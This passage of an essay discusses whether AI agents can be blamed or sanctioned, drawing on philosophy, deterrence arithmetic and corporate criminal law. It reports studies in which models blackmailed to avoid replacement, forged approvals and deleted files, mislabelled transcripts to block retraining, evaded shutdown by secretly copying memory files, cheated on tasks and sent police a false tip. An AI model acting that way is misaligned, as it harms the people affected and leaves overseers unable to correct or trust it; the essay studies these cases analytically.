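One of Keshet's examples is a model that in one conversation outputs the claim that people ought to keep promises and in another outputs a justification for breaking them, with no way to reconcile the two. This is a good objection in the case of a chatbot that forgets each conversation. But an agent with a memory file could retrieve the earlier claim, and its developers could make it treat that claim as a limit on later plans. Keshet doesn't discuss agents with memory and long-running goals, which are the hardest cases for the argument.

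Michael Bratman, whose work on agency Keshet cites, treats intentions as plans that last over time and rule out conflicting options. An agent that pursued a goal for weeks, turned down requests that would interfere with that goal and reported its own failures would have something very like an intention in this sense. Keshet could still object that the plan means nothing to the agent. If this means that the agent feels nothing about the plan, the objection becomes Véliz's. If it means that the agent lacks some ability, Keshet would have to say which one, and researchers could test for it.

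### Responsibility without feeling

The philosopher Christian List thinks suitable AI systems could be responsible in the way that organised groups such as companies can. According to Gogoshin, List sets three conditions. The system must be able to make moral judgements about its choices and respond to them correctly, it must be able to get the information those judgements require, and it must have enough control to choose between its options. None of the conditions mentions feelings. But List thinks consciousness matters for what people owe to a system, so he allows that a machine could have duties to people who owe it little or nothing.

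Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face met part of this standard, because they judged the attack unethical before they joined in. The fact that they still took part doesn't prove that they lacked the capacity to act on that judgement, since people often act against their better judgement. To find out whether the agents had this capacity, investigators would need to know how often such judgements change what they do.

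Gogoshin requires less of a responsible agent than List does, based on how people actually hold one another responsible. We can't see people's motives, we seldom ask why they behaved well, and their explanations for behaving badly are often unreliable. If a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to watch a match, the friend's resentment may teach him to turn up next time, but perhaps only to avoid another row. In Gogoshin's view, blame mostly trains people to comply with moral rules, whatever their reasons, so our practices require only the ability to comply reliably. On this view, a robot with that ability would be a responsible agent and a member of the moral community.

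The premises about blame are largely convincing, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. People may still care a great deal about motives they can't see. Someone whose hand has been trodden on stops feeling resentful when they learn it was an accident, which is the fact Strawson began with.

Oddly, the view would also exempt the systems that people most want to blame. Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral rules lack the relevant capacity, and so are not really responsible. By the same standard, GPT-5.6 Sol, which usually cheated in Ozer and Nti's tasks, would probably not be responsible for cheating, whereas the two Claude models that never cheated might be responsible if they did. This isn't absurd, since we blame reliable people for rare lapses.

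Gogoshin admits that robots couldn't do everything we want from a person we blame. They couldn't feel guilty, and a performance of sorrow wouldn't satisfy most victims. Gogoshin answers that an agent can be responsible even if there is never any point in blaming it.

### What blaming a machine would achieve

In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) ask whether blaming an AI system would do any good, setting aside whether the system can deserve it. One of their examples is a self-driving car that puts getting its passengers home quickly above the safety of pedestrians.

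On one view, blaming an autonomous car can be worthwhile even though it doesn't give the car what it deserves. Proponents reject the idea that it is good in itself for the guilty to suffer, and they doubt that blame could harm a car. Blame might improve the car's behaviour if the car could learn from it, or if it prompted engineers to change the car's priorities. It could also start a conversation about what went wrong. Even if the car had nothing useful to add, people could have that conversation among themselves, as they do about the crimes of slaveholders who died long ago. Pedestrians who condemn the car also stand up for their own safety and show listeners that they care about the safety of others.

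Blame can also be a way to adjust a relationship. Altehenger and Menges imagine replacing Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, with an AI system. Its users have trained it to put the staff plan first, but it starts spending its effort on finding bargains online, which leads to quarrels and needless dismissals. The users stop relying on it and order another. Altehenger and Menges count this response as a kind of blame, because the system failed to keep the priorities its users could reasonably expect. They conclude there is some reason to blame AI systems, though other considerations may outweigh it.

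This explains well why people condemn machines, but it gives little support to the idea that machines deserve it. Condemning slaveholders after their deaths makes sense because they deserved it when they were alive. The comparison therefore shows that blame can be worthwhile even if it never reaches its target, but not that it makes sense when the target isn't blameworthy. Users who replace the butler system are also hard to distinguish from people who return a faulty dishwasher, except that the system had priorities of a sort.

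Altehenger and Menges accept that whether to blame an AI system and whether it deserves blame are separate questions. They add that blaming the innocent is usually objectionable because it harms them, and that blame wouldn't harm an AI system. Véliz worries that it could harm everyone else, because the people who designed and deployed the system may escape notice and have less reason to be careful. Altehenger and Menges agree that this can be a good reason not to blame an AI system, but they think condemning one can still be worthwhile when the real culprit isn't available and a victim needs support. Shambaugh was in roughly that position for six days, when there was an agent to condemn but no known human.

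Part of the disagreement may come from treating responsibility as a single thing. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) aims to show how people can and cannot hold machines responsible. According to Gogoshin, Tigard uses David Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility: attributability, answerability and accountability, which in Shoemaker's sense depends on an agent's regard for other people. On this view, a machine could be responsible in one of these ways but not the others. Tigard acknowledges that this would differ from the fuller responsibility that people have.

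This fits the Rathbun agent fairly well. As long as the SOUL.md file stayed the same, the agent had a kind of combative character, so it was reasonable to call its post hostile. Its answerability was doubtful, because nobody could be sure that its stated reasons were its real ones. There is also no good evidence that it had, or could have had, any regard for Shambaugh. Resentment is mainly a response to a lack of regard from someone who could have shown it, so a person can sensibly call the agent hostile and still think it a mistake to resent it.

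It might not matter much if AI systems never deserve blame. Many writers fear a responsibility gap, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* traces to Andreas Matthias's argument that people become less responsible for machines as they lose control over them. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) assumes that AI systems cannot deserve blame and asks what would be lost. It argues that blame is mainly useful for encouraging good behaviour and getting harm repaired, and that there are often better ways to do both.

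The philosopher Bruce Waller gives the example of Toyota. The company used to punish mistakes on the assembly line, so workers hid small faults until these became large. It then began to treat each fault as information about the whole process and to value the workers who reported it, and the quality of its cars improved greatly. Similarly, after the PocketOS deletion, Railway added the missing delay without anyone having to settle what the agent deserved.

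But Toyota's method depended on workers who were willing to report problems. The Rathbun agent's operator was not willing at first, and a promise not to blame the agent would have given the operator no reason to come forward.

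## Whether sanctions can reach an AI system

A judge may send a burglar to prison for several reasons. Prison may discourage the burglar and others from burglary (deterrence), give him what he deserves (retribution) and change him so that he no longer wants to steal (reform). It also keeps him out of other people's houses (incapacitation), and it lets the judge publicly state that burglary is wrong (condemnation). Retribution depends most directly on moral blame, so an AI system that deserves no blame might still be worth sanctioning for another of these reasons.

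Some people who work with AI told Nguyen and colleagues that sanctions against an AI system were impossible, but gave no reason. The literature the researchers reviewed includes reasons, such as that an AI system has no body to imprison and can't feel remorse. These are strong objections to retribution but very weak ones to incapacitation.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

A penalty deters people only if they expect to lose more from an act than they gain. Economists since Gary Becker, who published the classic treatment in 1968, have put this roughly as:

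qS > G

Here G is what the act is worth to the person, S is the size of the penalty and q is the probability that someone imposes it. S can't be larger than what the person has to lose, even if the court announces a larger fine.

Suppose stealing a company's customer list is worth $50,000 to the thief, and the chance of a penalty is 25 per cent. The penalty then has to be more than $200,000 to deter the theft. For a person who owns a $300,000 flat, a fine of $250,000 has an expected cost of $62,500, which is enough. Fines alone can't deter someone with only $20,000, because the expected cost is at most $5,000. But the law can also imprison that person, and if prison would be as bad for them as losing $300,000, the threat adds $75,000 to the expected cost.

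A firm with $80,000 in assets faces an expected loss of at most $20,000. Raising the fine to $10 million makes no difference, because the firm cannot pay more than it has. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. The authorities could still deter it by catching thieves more than 62.5 per cent of the time, or by threatening its directors with prison.

An AI agent that owns nothing has no money to lose, so the expected penalty from a fine is zero even if the agent is certain to be caught. Better logs and identifiers raise the chance of catching it, but on their own they can't make a fine deter it.

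Arbel and colleagues propose letting AI systems run companies whose assets a court could seize. More generally, they argue that a competent agent, conscious or not, will avoid an act if the sanction for it would set back the agent's goals overall. Almost any goal requires computing power, so losing access to it could be a penalty.

The formula also works when only a test score is at stake. Suppose an agent would score 3 honestly and 9 by cheating, and a tester who catches it cheating gives it 0. Cheating gains it 6 and puts 9 at risk, so the chance of being caught has to be above two-thirds to deter it. The tester can't make up for poor detection with a harsher penalty, because the score can't go below zero. This assumes that the agent wants the score and thinks about the penalty before it acts.

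### What models do under threat

Some users threaten chatbots or offer them tips, hoping for better answers. Lennart Meincke and colleagues (2025) tested both tactics on difficult exam-style questions in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* and found that neither generally made a significant difference to accuracy. The result is weak evidence about deterrence, though, because a threat cannot improve the answers of a model that is already answering as well as it can.

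The prospect of replacement has had much larger effects. *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, had 16 models each play an email assistant at a fictional company. Each model read emails revealing that a new system would replace it later that day and that the executive responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The researchers wrote the emails so that blackmail seemed to be the only way to stop the replacement. In one version, they also gave the model a goal, serving American interests, that conflicted with the company's new direction. This table gives the percentage of runs in which each of four models attempted blackmail.

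| What the model faced | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement and a conflict of goals | 96 | 96 | 79 | 80 |
| Replacement by a system with the same goals | 86 | 73 | 66 | about 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers had adjusted the scenario to bring out bad behaviour in two Claude models, so the rates don't predict how often any model would do this at work. But comparing the rows shows that the threat was enough to change what some models did, which is necessary for deterrence.

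But the threat made the models behave worse. A legal penalty punishes misconduct, whereas the models in this study already faced a loss and could avoid it through misconduct. They were more like a defendant who bribes a witness than someone deterred from committing a crime. A direct instruction not to use anyone's personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent. The instruction included no penalty, so the reduction is evidence that the model partly follows rules, not that it fears sanctions.

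*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which the possible sanction was closer to a legal penalty. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as a cybersecurity agent, had introduced security procedures without permission and forged a manager's name as the approver. After learning that it could lose the right to edit the system for making unauthorised changes, it deleted files. People also destroy evidence when they fear punishment, which is one reason obstructing justice is a separate crime. This was a single transcript, so it doesn't show how common the response is.

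The same researchers also ran a more controlled experiment, in which models graded transcripts of a Claude model refusing an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". The prompt included a sentence about which label would lead developers to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4 per cent of gradings when the correct label would have this effect, compared with 3.3 per cent when the wrong label would. Models from other developers changed their labels much less, though the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models were especially likely to approve of.

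Opus 4.8 was sensitive to a stated consequence, even one that would fall on future models and might not affect the grader at all. This might encourage a legislator, but in every experiment someone had explicitly told the model about the consequence.

### From a threat in a prompt to a law

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes suggested in 1897 that the way to understand the law is to look at it as a bad man would. The bad man cares nothing for ethics, but he wants to know what the courts will do to him. For the law to deter him, he must at least remember it when nobody mentions it, worry more about a large fine than a small one, and react the same way however someone words the threat.

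The experiments don't show that models can respond to a distant or uncertain penalty. In the blackmail study, the model read about a loss that was certain and only hours away. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. If that is right, the model may have been continuing a familiar kind of story, and it might have behaved differently in a story with the same stakes but a different plot.

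The model's behaviour also seems to depend a good deal on whether it classifies its situation as real or as a test. When Anthropic instructed Claude Opus 4 to consider this first, it blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs it classified as real and 6.5 per cent of those it classified as tests.

Researchers could test deterrence better by attaching a penalty to a particular act and leaving the model to remember the rule or look it up. They would then vary the size of the penalty and the chance of detection separately. If misconduct fell as the expected penalty, qS, rose across many different wordings, the model would meet Holmes's standard.

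Sifakis (2026) argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that a trustworthy agent must not only behave well but also be able to understand the norms that apply to it and take account of them. Deterrence can work without this understanding, but a system that obeys only to avoid punishment needs constant supervision.

### Retraining and recall

To reform a burglar, a prison has to give him reasons to change. It can offer to teach him a trade or try to persuade him to think about his victims, and he can refuse. A developer that retrains a model changes its weights directly, without its agreement and without giving it a reason to behave differently.

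Retraining can work very well. According to The Jerusalem Post, Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards have stopped blackmailing people in these tests. Some of the training resembles moral education. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which reduced its own misconduct on one test to about zero. Training on cases close to the test also improved the score, but not the model's behaviour in separate audits. The parallel with education is limited because a student can decide that a teacher is wrong, whereas the same methods could presumably have taught the model something much worse.

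A model that recognises a test might behave well only for the test, as a prisoner may behave well only for the parole board. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing the internal signs of this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its blackmail rate from zero to about 7 per cent. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4, had a rate of 79 per cent in the 2025 study, so most of the improvement seems genuine.

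The grading experiment points to another weakness. Developers increasingly use models to decide which behaviour to train away, and a grader that disagrees with the training can mislead them, like a prison psychologist who falsifies a report to spare an inmate a treatment. A stricter definition of compliance reduced Claude Mythos Preview's error rate from 85.6 to 6.7 per cent, mostly because the model began to refuse to give a label, which its developer permits.

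Incapacitating a model only requires that somebody can stop it, whether or not it intended the harm, understood the rule or can feel anything. Jailing one burglar doesn't stop other burglars with the same habits, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it and stop every copy at once, including copies that would have done the same thing later. Counting agents by model is enough for a recall, though it was too crude to show which agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

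AI systems fit one purpose of punishment, preventing further harm, better than people do. Imprisoning everyone who resembled a convicted burglar would be outrageous, but if a developer withdraws a model because some copies did harm, the main objection is that customers lose a useful service. This assumes that AI systems have no interests of their own that count morally.

A recall affects only the copies the firm controls. People who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using it, and losing one model would hardly have affected the operator of the Rathbun agent, who switched between several providers. An agent might also try to escape a shutdown. Lynch and colleagues simulated an agent modelled on Rathbun, ran it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and instructed it to shut down gracefully if asked. When its operator asked, it copied its memory files to a public site and invited readers to make more copies.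 When told to remove them, it took down the public request but secretly kept another copy. The files contained notes, not the model itself, so Google could still have cut off the agent's access to the model.

### Wanting to punish a machine

Retributivists hold that wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve to, even if their suffering prevents nothing. Retributive punishment could therefore apply to an AI system only if the system were blameworthy and capable of suffering, and there is no good evidence that any current system is both.

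John Danaher argued in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that people will still want to punish somebody even if sanctions can't reach an AI system.

1. When an agent causes serious harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment.
2. As robots do more, they will cause more of these harms.
3. Robots don't deserve punishment, and often their makers and users won't either.
4. People will therefore increasingly want retribution when nobody is a fitting target for it.

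Danaher calls this mismatch a retribution gap. He worries that people will punish scapegoats, or lose confidence in a legal system that punishes nobody. He also notes that anyone who thinks retribution is a mistake could see the gap as an opportunity to abandon retribution.

Surveys support the first premise. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Gabriel Lima and colleagues asked 3,559 people about cases of harm by automated agents. Respondents wanted to punish the agents even though they didn't attribute mental states to them. They doubted that punishment would achieve deterrence or retribution. They were also unwilling to give the agents assets or physical independence, and agents without these would have little that could be taken away.

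Markus Kneer and Markus Christen (2024) asked people in the United States, Japan and Germany about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Many were willing to hold the weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. The second result is more worrying, because a commander could then reduce their own blame by using an autonomous weapon.

These surveys used short fictional cases, and respondents could agree that a machine should be punished without facing any consequences themselves. Some may have meant only that they were angry and that somebody should do something. Danaher's third premise is also less secure than his first. In the Rathbun case, there was a person who may well have deserved blame, but nobody could find them.

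### Condemnation and the false police tip

The philosopher Joel Feinberg pointed out in 1965 that a prison sentence expresses condemnation, whereas a parking ticket does not. The public can understand that condemnation even if the offender ignores it, so condemning an AI system isn't necessarily pointless. Officials still have to decide whose conduct to condemn, a choice they faced in October 2026.

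Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had submitted "a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". The report did not name the organisations involved, but the Philadelphia police confirmed that one of the forms was theirs. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the report's account.

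On 18 July, an automated test had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms in general. The model wrote in the form, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and named a street from the page. The page contained no description of the killer. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective followed it up.

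Anthropic thought that this and the other cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". But according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the police criticised the company for taking two months to report the tip. Stanciuc reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force then told AI firms it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility".

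All this condemnation was directed at companies, which was reasonable. The police objected to a delay, and people at Anthropic were the ones who could have reported the tip sooner. The models were instead incapacitated, because Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

Haiku 4.5 was also the first Claude model to stop blackmailing people in tests. That improvement may be real, since blackmail and inventing a tip are different kinds of misconduct, but it evidently didn't carry over to this situation.

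In Pennsylvania, a person who pretends to the police to have information about a crime can go to prison for up to a year. That gives a human prankster a good reason not to submit the form. A model has no liberty to lose, and nothing in Anthropic's published description suggests that the law figured in Haiku 4.5's reasoning.

### Reporting someone at no personal risk

The false tip seems to have come from a badly specified task rather than a sense of duty, but models do sometimes report people on moral grounds. BGR quotes Anthropic's 2025 warning that Claude Opus 4, if told to act boldly, might lock users out of systems or email the police and the media about apparent wrongdoing. Anthropic added that the model could make a mistake if users gave it misleading information. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal et al., 2025) used staged cases of misconduct and found that agents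 reported to outsiders much more often when instructed to act morally, and less often when they had a more complicated task or more obvious alternatives.

A human whistleblower usually risks a job and perhaps a career. Someone who breaks a law in protest risks arrest, and John Rawls argued that willingness to accept the legal consequences helps to show that the person is sincere and respects the law in general. Such risks also make people check their facts, since a false accusation could have serious consequences for them. But the risks silence many people who are right, so many countries prohibit employers from retaliating against whistleblowers, though often only if the whistleblower had reasonable grounds.

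When a model reports someone, another person may bear the risk. In one of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 worked under the name Atlas at a fictional version of Anthropic. It found evidence that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result and escalated the matter to the chief executive, who said he had decided to proceed. After the release, Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. Atlas then gave the evidence to Jenny, a junior researcher, and drafted a question for her to post where other laboratories would see it. Jenny feared she would "lose everything" if she went public. Atlas warned her about the danger and said it wasn't asking her to be a whistleblower, but it kept sending her updates that made acting seem more urgent.

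Lynch asks in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026), "who is accountable for what Claude just did?" In the same article, Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, objects that researchers can set up such scenarios to get a particular outcome. The simulations also suggest that direct leaks are rare, since a model itself sent confidential information outside the company in only 9 of 260 runs (20 for each of 13 models). This count excludes cases of coaching like Jenny's, which the researchers could not reliably detect automatically.

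Even a low rate of false reports could do a lot of damage at scale. Suppose an agent handles a million tasks, of which 100 involve fraud. It reports 90 of the frauds and wrongly reports one in every thousand honest tasks. That makes about 1,000 false accusations, or about eleven for every correct one. O'Reilly's *whistle blowing models* warns of this kind of error and predicts that people who think creatively or differently will be harmed by it.

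Some other safeguard therefore has to replace the personal risk that human whistleblowers face. A person could check the evidence and put their own name to any accusation before it leaves the organisation. Alternatively, models could be allowed to refuse to help but not to accuse. According to Lynch and colleagues, OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules in July 2026 both favoured this second approach, although Anthropic's were ambiguous in Atlas's situation. A mistaken refusal usually wastes some of a user's time, whereas a mistaken accusation can start a police investigation of an innocent person.

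Developers can also run a model through many thousands of staged cases, most of them innocent, and count its false accusations, which nobody can do with a human whistleblower. In the example above, most of the agent's accusations would be true only if it wrongly reported fewer than one honest task in 11,000.

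## How corporations meet the requirements, and where AI systems differ

Companies can't go to prison or feel remorse either. Edward Thurlow, Britain's Lord Chancellor in the late eighteenth century, reportedly asked how anyone could expect a corporation to have a conscience when it had "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". Courts still fine companies for crimes and can even convict them of manslaughter. Some writers conclude that courts could treat AI systems the same way. *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* (Bhargava and Velasquez, 2019) collects several examples, including Gabriel Hallevy's claim that it would be unreasonable to accept criminal liability for corporations and reject it for AI systems, which imitate human attributes "much better than do abstract corporations".

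A company easily meets some of the requirements for accountability. A claimant can find it in a public register, and it can own property for a court to seize. It is harder to see how a company could be at fault, since everything it does seems to be done by some person.

### A discount on sugar

English lawyers once thought a company couldn't commit a crime. In a law report from about 1700, Chief Justice John Holt rules that a corporation "is not indictable, although the particular members of it are". The leading American case against this view is the US Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909).

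In 1904 the railway's published rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was usually 23 cents per 100 pounds. Its traffic managers agreed to refund 5 cents so that a Detroit dealer wouldn't send the sugar by water. Federal law prohibited such rebates because they favoured some customers over others. The trial court fined the assistant traffic manager a total of $6,000 and the railway a total of $108,000 on six counts each.

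The railway argued that neither its directors nor its shareholders had authorised a crime, and that the fine would punish innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. The judges reasoned that a company can act only through people, so what those people do and know while using the authority it gave them can count as its own. Courts already applied this rule, known as *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), in lawsuits seeking damages from employers. The judges also quoted a legal treatise's argument that if a corporation can level mountains and run railway cars, "it can intend to do it".

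Another company was charged under a law that prescribed both a fine and imprisonment. It argued that because it couldn't be imprisoned, it shouldn't be punished at all. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument and held that a company could still be fined.

These decisions make it easy to convict a company, but they don't show that a company can itself be at fault. The railway's managers broke the law on purpose, and the judges attributed that purpose to the railway.

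### A verdict that most members reject

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the philosopher Peter French argued that companies have intentions of their own. He pointed to a company's internal decision structure. This has a chart of who holds which position and who may decide what, as well as rules for recognising when a decision counts as the company's.

Suppose three executives of an oil company vote to join a cartel. One may want a promotion, and another may be tired of arguing. But if they follow the procedure and the decision fits company policy, then on French's view the company has joined for a reason of its own, such as higher profits. Critics replied that people in companies often ignore the official organization chart. This objection to French's description is fair, although informal habits can also give a company a settled way of deciding.

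Philip Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) sets three conditions for holding an agent responsible, which he and Christian List also use in *Group Agency* (2011). The agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the value of its options, and be able to act on that judgement. A ferry company could meet all three if its board had to choose between a cheap ship and a safe one, heard evidence about both, and had the money to buy either.

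The same is true of the directors, so mentioning the company may seem unnecessary. List and Pettit's answer relies on a problem with voting called the discursive dilemma. For example, the light showing whether a ferry's bow doors are shut might break. Under the company's rules, the ferry then sails if the crew can check the doors by eye and the sea is calm, and otherwise it stays in port. Three safety officers vote on the two questions separately.

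| | Can the crew check the doors? | Is the sea calm? | Should the ferry sail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dunn | Yes | No | No |
| Ellis | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The officers find that the crew can check the doors and that the sea is calm, each by two votes to one. Under the rules, the ferry sails, though only Carter thinks it should. With three questions, a group can even reach a verdict that every member rejects. *Responsibility Gaps* describes Pettit's own example, in which a committee of three at an employee-owned firm votes on three conditions for a pay cut. Each member votes against a different condition, so all three oppose the pay cut, but every condition gets two votes and the pay cut goes ahead.

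If the ferry sinks, Dunn and Ellis can each point out that they thought it should stay in port. Carter was wrong, but perhaps reasonably so given the evidence. Yet the company sent the ferry out on the view that it was safe. That view can't be a summary of what the officers thought, because most of them thought the opposite. This is why List and Pettit think a company can be at fault even when its members have good excuses.

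The example shows that a group's judgement can differ from its members', but it is less convincing about fault. Dunn and Ellis could have added up the votes and objected before the ferry left. Somebody also wrote the rule that gave the officers no vote on whether to sail.

Jiang and Naumov's *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) offers a way to describe the position of the person who wrote the rule. One of its examples is a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the organiser assigned it to a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. Otherwise, the organiser is responsible for the fact that no reviewer is. Jiang and Naumov prove that when people act one after another, and each acts only once, somebody is always responsible, either for the outcome or, at some higher level, for the lack of a responsible person. But "responsible" here means only that the person had some way to prevent the outcome,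 even if they didn't know about it, so the proof doesn't establish that anyone deserves blame.

Jiang and Naumov also report a result by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees about votes like the ferry vote. A procedure can avoid both responsibility gaps and fragmented responsibility (roughly, different people being responsible for different parts of a decision) only if one person dictates the outcome. The ferry company could therefore make it clear whom to blame by letting Carter decide everything, but this would not have stopped the ferry from sailing.

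### Whose guilty mind counts

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in March 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing nearly two hundred people. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a description of the ferry company as "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom, but no individual seemed guilty enough to match the scale of the disaster.

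British law at the time made it hard to convict the company instead. According to HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability*, a company could be guilty only if someone representing its "directing mind and will", usually a director or someone of similar rank, had committed the offence. A manslaughter case against the ferry company collapsed in 1990 because prosecutors couldn't prove that any one such person was guilty. Baker McKenzie's *The new senior manager test* (2026) explains that the rule made large firms harder to convict than small ones, because the owner of a small firm often does the work and makes the mistakes, while the directors of a large one may take no part in the work.

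Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes how Parliament has since made companies easier to convict, in stages. Parliament began with targeted offences, such as corporate manslaughter and failing to prevent certain economic crimes. From December 2023, a company was also guilty of an economic crime if a senior manager committed it while acting within their authority. On 29 June 2026, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act extended this rule to all offences.

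Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that "senior manager" is likely to cover anyone with a significant role in deciding how to run the whole or a substantial part of an organisation's activities, whatever their job title. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) notes that a company can be guilty even if it was the victim of its own manager's crime. Hargreaves (2026), in *Section 250*, adds that reasonable precautions are no defence. The new rule therefore makes companies easier to convict without bringing the law much closer to the fault that List and Pettit have in mind, because guilt under it depends on a senior manager's crime and not on how carefully the company was run.

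Other laws test for fault in the organisation itself. Australia's federal Criminal Code lets prosecutors prove a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness by showing that its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. In British corporate manslaughter cases, the jury may consider whether attitudes and accepted practices in the organisation encouraged the safety failure. Tests like these come closer to identifying what was wrong with the ferry company.

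An AI agent's misconduct doesn't fit any of these rules well. The American rule attributes people's knowledge and purposes to their employer, and section 250 applies only if a senior manager commits an offence. If nobody at OpenAI committed an offence in the Hugging Face breach, section 250 wouldn't apply, however many managers it covers. A culture test looks more promising, because investigators could ask whether staff habitually ignored warnings, such as the message boards they found weeks before the attack. But the Australian code still requires that an employee, agent or officer of the company carried out the act, and a court would probably not count software as any of these.

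### Whether fining companies works, and who pays

The judges in *New York Central* had a practical reason for their decision. They thought it was common knowledge that the laws against rebates "could not be effectually enforced" as long as only individuals faced punishment, because the companies got the benefit.

The sums in the case show why this might be so. One count concerned a rebate of $1,524.99, which at 5 cents per 100 pounds covered about 3 million pounds of sugar. The railways kept about $5,500 after the refund. If only the manager had been liable, the company could have paid his $1,000 fine on that count and still come out well ahead. But the company's fine was $18,000. Even if the whole $5,500 had been its profit, it should have expected to lose money on the rebate if the chance of conviction was above about 31 per cent.

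So the fine was large enough to deter a company that expected prosecutors to catch it fairly often. It is unclear whether such fines did deter companies. Congress made companies liable for rebates in February 1903, and the railway still paid these rebates the following year, but one conviction can't show how many other railways stopped. The judges cited a regulator's reports on the old law's failure without comparing the number of rebates before and after the change.

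According to Baker McKenzie, the Home Office presents section 250 as a deterrent, but it has been in force for less than six months, and there is no better evidence yet on whether it works. Counting convictions later won't settle the question either, since a broader law can produce more convictions even if companies commit fewer crimes.

Pettit suggests that corporate penalties might work by giving shareholders a reason to put checks on managers whose actions could cost the company money. Bhargava and Velasquez quote John Hasnas, a prominent critic of corporate criminal liability, who nonetheless has "no doubt" that fear of punishment can lead managers to set up compliance programmes and reduce wrongdoing by employees. Section 250 gives companies no credit in court for having such a programme, but they avoid conviction if it prevents the crime.

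Prosecutors sometimes also require a company to accept an outside monitor, who checks whether it is reforming. Simply comparing companies with and without monitors would be misleading, because those that get one usually had worse problems to begin with.

In *The Discordance of New York Central Jazz*, Hasnas (2010) argues that corporate punishment is unjust even if it works. He calls the 1909 decision a serious mistake because making one party criminally liable for another's crime conflicts with the central values of criminal law. He considers corporate punishment a form of collective punishment. Shareholders lose money, customers may pay higher prices, and a cleaner may lose their job, although none of them took part in the crime. Velasquez has also argued that the people who did take part may escape punishment if prosecutors concentrate on the company.

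Prosecutors can stop individuals from escaping liability by charging them as well as the company, as they did with the railway's managers. The objection about shareholders is harder to answer. Shareholders do profit from a company's crimes, and they normally can't lose more than they paid for their shares, but someone who bought shares in the railway in 1908 would have helped pay the fine for rebates that never benefited them. The objection is weaker when a company has to compensate a victim, because somebody has to bear that loss, and the victim is usually just as innocent as the shareholders.

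Bhargava and Velasquez point out that punishing an AI system wouldn't harm innocent members because, unlike a corporation, it has no shareholders or cleaners. Punishment could still harm innocent customers who depend on the system. For the system to pay a fine, someone would first have to give it money or let it earn some.

### The people inside a company

Bhargava and Velasquez argue that we can't use the debate about corporate responsibility to decide whether AI systems are responsible, because companies consist of people and act through them. They imagine an AI system that discriminates when approving mortgages because a racist programmer designed it. The system would keep discriminating even if the programmer later abandoned racism, whereas if everyone in a racist company abandoned it, they would also begin to remove the company's racist policies.

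This difference affects several of the requirements. When a judge condemns a company, some of the people in it understand what the judge means, and a few may be ashamed. They can find the rule that led to the crime and change it. They also have personal reasons to do so, since they could lose their jobs or, if they committed crimes themselves, go to jail. A condemned AI system would have to do all this without any such people, or else the firm that made it would give the account and make the repair on its behalf.

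Bhargava and Velasquez also doubt that companies are morally responsible at all. They argue that if the people who carried out a bad act are responsible for it, the company has an excuse, because it could do only what those people made it do. If none of them is responsible, it doesn't follow that the company is. Suppose BP seems responsible for an oil spill because no employee was, but a foreign government's mole turns out to have caused it. BP is clearly not to blame, yet hardly anything about BP has changed. This is inexplicable if a company is automatically to blame whenever none of its members is.

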